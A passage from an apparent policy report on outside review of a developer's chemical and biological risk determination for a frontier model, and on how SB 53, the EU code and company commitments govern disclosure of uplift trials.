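*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent analysis from September 2026, makes a similar complaint. It agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but notes that this conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts. It also found no sign that a third party had assessed the unpublished chemical and biological evidence. Frontier Design's exercise involved outsiders, but it supplied one piece of evidence and did not review the whole decision. The review recommends giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data, answering its follow-up questions and letting it publish its conclusions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has already done something like this for one of Anthropic's wider risk reports, so the arrangement is feasible.

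California's SB 53 and the EU's voluntary code apply to uplift trials only indirectly, through a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment, which could mention a trial that informed it, but the developer doesn't have to report the trial's arms, the spread of its results or the statistical test used. The EU's AI Office may see more detail than the public does.

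Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish a list of the trials it began. The companies' own promises go a little further in places. *STREAM (ChemBio)* records that OpenAI has said it will publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for each deployment decision. "Scope" may or may not include trials that the company began and did not report.
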